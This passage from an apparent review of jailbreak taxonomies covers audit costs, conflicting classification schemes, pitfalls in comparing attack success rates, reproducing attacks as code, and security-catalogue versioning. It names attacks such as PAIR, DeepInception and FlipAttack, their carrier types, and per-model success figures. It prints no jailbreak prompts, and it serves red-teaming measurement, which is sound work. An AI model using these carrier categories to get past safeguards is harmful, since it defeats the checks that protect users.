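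That improvement is weak evidence by itself, because a larger dictionary should describe almost anything better. A language model may also describe an unfamiliar trick in familiar words. But if the main finding is right, much of the growth in published attacks comes from recombination. That would strengthen the case for giving each prompt several labels from a fairly short list of skills.

The counts from Iyer and colleagues partly fit this pattern. In the heavily studied area of attack generation, 2,465 mentions reduced to 492 distinct methods, or about five mentions per method. In information disclosure, 101 mentions reduced to 84 methods, or about 1.2 per method. New work on attack generation mostly repeats known methods, while information disclosure is still largely unexplored. Part of the difference in mentions per method comes from a few famous algorithms that nearly every paper mentions.

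### What an audit costs

Suppose a reviewer reads ten examples from each class, at one minute per example. Reviewing WildTeaming's 5,688 clusters would then take 56,880 minutes, or 948 hours, which is about 24 weeks of full-time work. Measuring agreement requires a second reviewer, which doubles the total hours.

Reading examples from each class shows whether they belong together, but not whether two classes are duplicates. The last column of the next table assumes one minute to compare each pair of classes.

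| Taxonomy | Classes | Reading ten examples per class | Comparing every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons | 17 | 3 hours | 2 hours |
| Iyer and colleagues | 507 | 85 hours | 2,138 hours |
| WildTeaming | 5,688 | 948 hours | 269,564 hours |

The time needed to read every class grows in proportion to the number of classes, but the time needed to compare every pair grows with the square of that number. For WildTeaming, comparing every pair would take one person about 130 years. If software first picked out the five nearest neighbours of each cluster, a reviewer would have at most 28,440 pairs to compare, which would take 474 hours. However, this relies on embeddings to find duplicates that the embeddings failed to merge in the first place.

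The 948 hours is a maximum, since many classes have fewer than ten examples. If at least 71% of WildTeaming's clusters contain a single mention, as Heaps' law would suggest, the reading would take at most about 340 hours. But a reader can't tell from one example whether a class groups similar attacks.

### What random sampling saves and misses

Sampling makes an audit practical. If a reviewer checks ten examples from each of 300 randomly chosen classes, the work takes 50 hours. If 20% of those classes are incoherent, the share across the whole taxonomy is probably between about 15% and 25%, which is accurate enough for many purposes.

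From the sample, the team would then know that roughly 1,140 of the 5,688 classes were faulty, but it would have identified only the faulty classes in the sample, about 60 of them.

Random sampling is even worse at finding duplicates. If every class in the list had exactly one duplicate, a sample of 300 classes would contain only about eight duplicate pairs, so a reviewer who compared the sampled classes with each other could easily conclude that duplicates were rare. The reviewer should instead compare each sampled class with its nearest neighbours in the whole list. Checking five neighbours per class would add 25 hours.

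An audit's result also depends on whether the team samples classes or mentions. A random sample of mentions gives more weight to common tactics, so it is the right way to estimate how often the labels are correct in practice. But a sample of 1,000 mentions has less than a 1% chance of including a given tactic that appears only once in the 105,438. The team could therefore report high accuracy without checking the rare classes, which are the most likely to be either mistakes or new discoveries.

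### Different names, units and versions

Reusing a taxonomy in another laboratory is difficult even if its classes are sound. Iyer and colleagues found that one algorithm can have dozens of names. Counts are also hard to compare because the units differ, so a list with 5,688 entries isn't necessarily ten times as complete as one with 507. WildTeaming counts clusters of definitions, AutoDAN-Turbo counts stored strategies, including combinations, and MLCommons counts mechanisms.

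Different taxonomies can also classify the same attack very differently. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives every attack a search label, which describes how the attacker finds a prompt, and a carrier label, which describes how the prompt packages the request. The next table compares these labels with the types that Xu and colleagues chose.

| Attack | Type in Xu and colleagues | Search in *Jailbreak Foundry* | Carrier in *Jailbreak Foundry* |
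|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Language model | Revision using the target's answers | Story or role |
| ReNeLLM | Strategy | Several candidates | Story or role |
| DeepInception | Multi-round | Single prompt | Story or role |
| FlipAttack | Shuffle | Single prompt | Obfuscation |
| QueryAttack | Strategy | Single prompt | Formal structure, such as code |

The first three attacks have the same carrier but three different types. DeepInception is classified as a conversation in one scheme and as a single prompt in the other. A lab that combined results from both schemes without checking would be adding up different things.

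Two labels work better here because they separate how an attack is generated from how it works. Fang and colleagues use four kinds of search and five kinds of carrier, so nine definitions describe 20 combinations. But the fifth carrier is a catch-all for attacks that mix several strategies, and *Adversarial Déjà Vu* predicts that such recombined attacks will be common.

Changes between versions are another obstacle. Clustering the data again after an update can move prompts between clusters and renumber the clusters, so last year's cluster 412 may have no counterpart this year. Changing the labelling model can also move attacks, even if the taxonomy stays the same. Switching between Claude and Gemini could move more than a third of them to different leaves of Iyer and colleagues' taxonomy, judging by how often the two models disagreed.

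### When success rates can be compared

Laboratories want shared classes mainly to compare success rates, and a different mix of attacks alone makes that comparison misleading. Suppose role-play succeeds 40% of the time against a model and encoding 10%. A laboratory whose test is 80% role-play and 20% encoding reports an overall success rate of 34%. A second laboratory with the opposite mix reports 16% for the same model. Publishing a separate rate for each class would solve this if both laboratories defined the classes the same way.

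*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that a comparison of two rates is fair only if they estimate quantities that make sense to compare and each measures its quantity accurately.

Their main example of a failure on the first condition is a published comparison between GCG and a method called Generation Exploitation, which changes the settings that control how a model samples its text. The reported rates were 31% and 89%. For GCG, the researchers had generated one response per request. For the other method, they had generated 392 and used a scoring model to pick the most promising. If each attempt has only a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is:

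1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%

The extra attempts could therefore explain much of the gap. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent Llama 2 7B 160 requests with no jailbreak, and sampled 50 responses to each at a setting that makes the output very random. At least one response was judged successful for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model had scored 88%, though with a different judge. A new attack that is allowed many attempts should at least beat repeating the request without a jailbreak.

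Measurements can be inaccurate because of the requests or the judge. The 160 requests came from that earlier study, which presented them as violations of AI companies' policies, but one asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which hardly any policy would forbid. A judge can make different mistakes on different models. In one of the paper's examples, two models have the same true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. It misses more successes on one and raises more false alarms on the other, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

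Small technical choices also affect the ASR, so two laboratories can test the same class, attack and model and get different results. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran GCG against one Llama model with several reasonable versions of the prompt format, numerical precision and character filter. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85%, and it fell to 47% when they left out the system message, the developer's standing instructions to the model.

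### Sharing attacks that run

One remedy is to share working code along with the definitions. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, one language model reads a paper and plans the implementation, a second writes the code, and a third checks it line by line against the plan. Fang and colleagues reproduced 30 attacks this way, in an average of 28 minutes each. The success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones.

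That average combines larger errors in both directions, from 16 points too low to 20 points too high, with a typical gap of 5.7 points. It also slightly overstates how well the system did, because the system made another attempt to improve attacks that fell more than ten points short of the published rate, but not those that scored too high.

The project also shows that a written description can leave out details that make an attack stronger. For five attacks, the researchers compared versions built from the paper alone with versions that also used the original code. The average ASR was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it. A definition in a taxonomy is much shorter than a paper, so two laboratories working from definitions alone could build attacks of very different strength, which is a drawback of the MLCommons decision to withhold its attacks.

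With the attacks in one system, the researchers could run all 30 on ten models, using the same requests and the same judge. A single rate per model is a poor summary of the results because success varied widely between attacks. GPT-5.1 had an average ASR of 29.5%, but individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 9.1%, yet one attack succeeded 82% of the time.

The carrier labels helped explain these differences. Requests in a formal structure succeeded 65.2% of the time against GPT-5.1 and 2.1% against GPT-OSS-120B. Only three of the 30 attacks use that carrier, so the gap could reflect those attacks rather than the whole class. Each attack kept its own default settings, including the number of attempts, so the results are better for comparing models under the same attack than for comparing attacks.

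Fang and colleagues leave for future work versioned releases with tests to keep old and new results comparable. Until these exist, a laboratory that cites a result from the collection should record which copy of the code it used.

### How security catalogues retire entries

Computer security has dealt with the same problem for much longer. The American non-profit MITRE maintains CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), a list of software and hardware weakness types, and ATT&CK, a catalogue of what intruders do inside computer systems. It also maintains ATLAS, which applies the ATT&CK format to attacks on AI systems.

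Catalogues such as CWE and ATT&CK give each entry an identifier that doesn't depend on its name. CWE-79 is cross-site scripting, and a report that cites the number stays clear even if people rename the weakness. ATT&CK gives phishing the code T1566 and adds a suffix for narrower techniques, so T1566.001 is phishing with a malicious attachment. A team can record the narrow code and still compare its results with those of a team that recorded only the broad one.

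MITRE publishes CWE and ATT&CK in numbered versions and keeps retired entries on record. CWE marks an obsolete entry as deprecated and usually directs readers to a better one. ATT&CK distinguishes between revoked entries, which have a replacement, and deprecated ones, which don't. Someone who finds an old code in a report can therefore still look up what it meant.

When the system in *Peer Pressure* prunes its strategy library by deleting a weak attack skill, the deletion may help the attacker, but a later reader of the results may be unable to tell what the skill was. An automatic taxonomy could instead move the entry to an archive, with its definition, the date and the class that replaced it. This would shorten the active list and keep earlier results readable.

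ATT&CK bases its techniques on behaviour observed in real intrusions, much as MLCommons requires a documented attack for every leaf. Human review makes both catalogues slower to update than an automatic system. A red team that can't wait could give new classes provisional identifiers and make them permanent only after review.

### A long list as training data

Most of these problems arise when people use a taxonomy for measurement. An untidy list arguably does little harm when a developer wants examples for safety training. If two classes are duplicates, the model trains on the same trick in two wordings, which may help it recognise a third. Nobody has to read all the definitions or agree on where one class ends.

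WildTeaming's results support this reply. The jailbreaks in its WildJailbreak dataset use tactics from the same automatic list whose clusters are hard to tell apart. Training on more of this dataset gradually made the model safer against both plain requests and jailbreaks. Training on either kind of prompt also improved safety on the other, and a mixture of both worked best.

But those experiments didn't vary the number of distinct tactics. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* addresses this more directly and concludes that covering more skills and adding more data both matter. Duplicate classes would then hurt training too. If one trick fills 300 classes and another fills only one, a developer who draws classes at random will show the model the first trick about 300 times as often. The developer might take the number of classes as a sign of broad coverage and not notice how few examples the second trick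 has.
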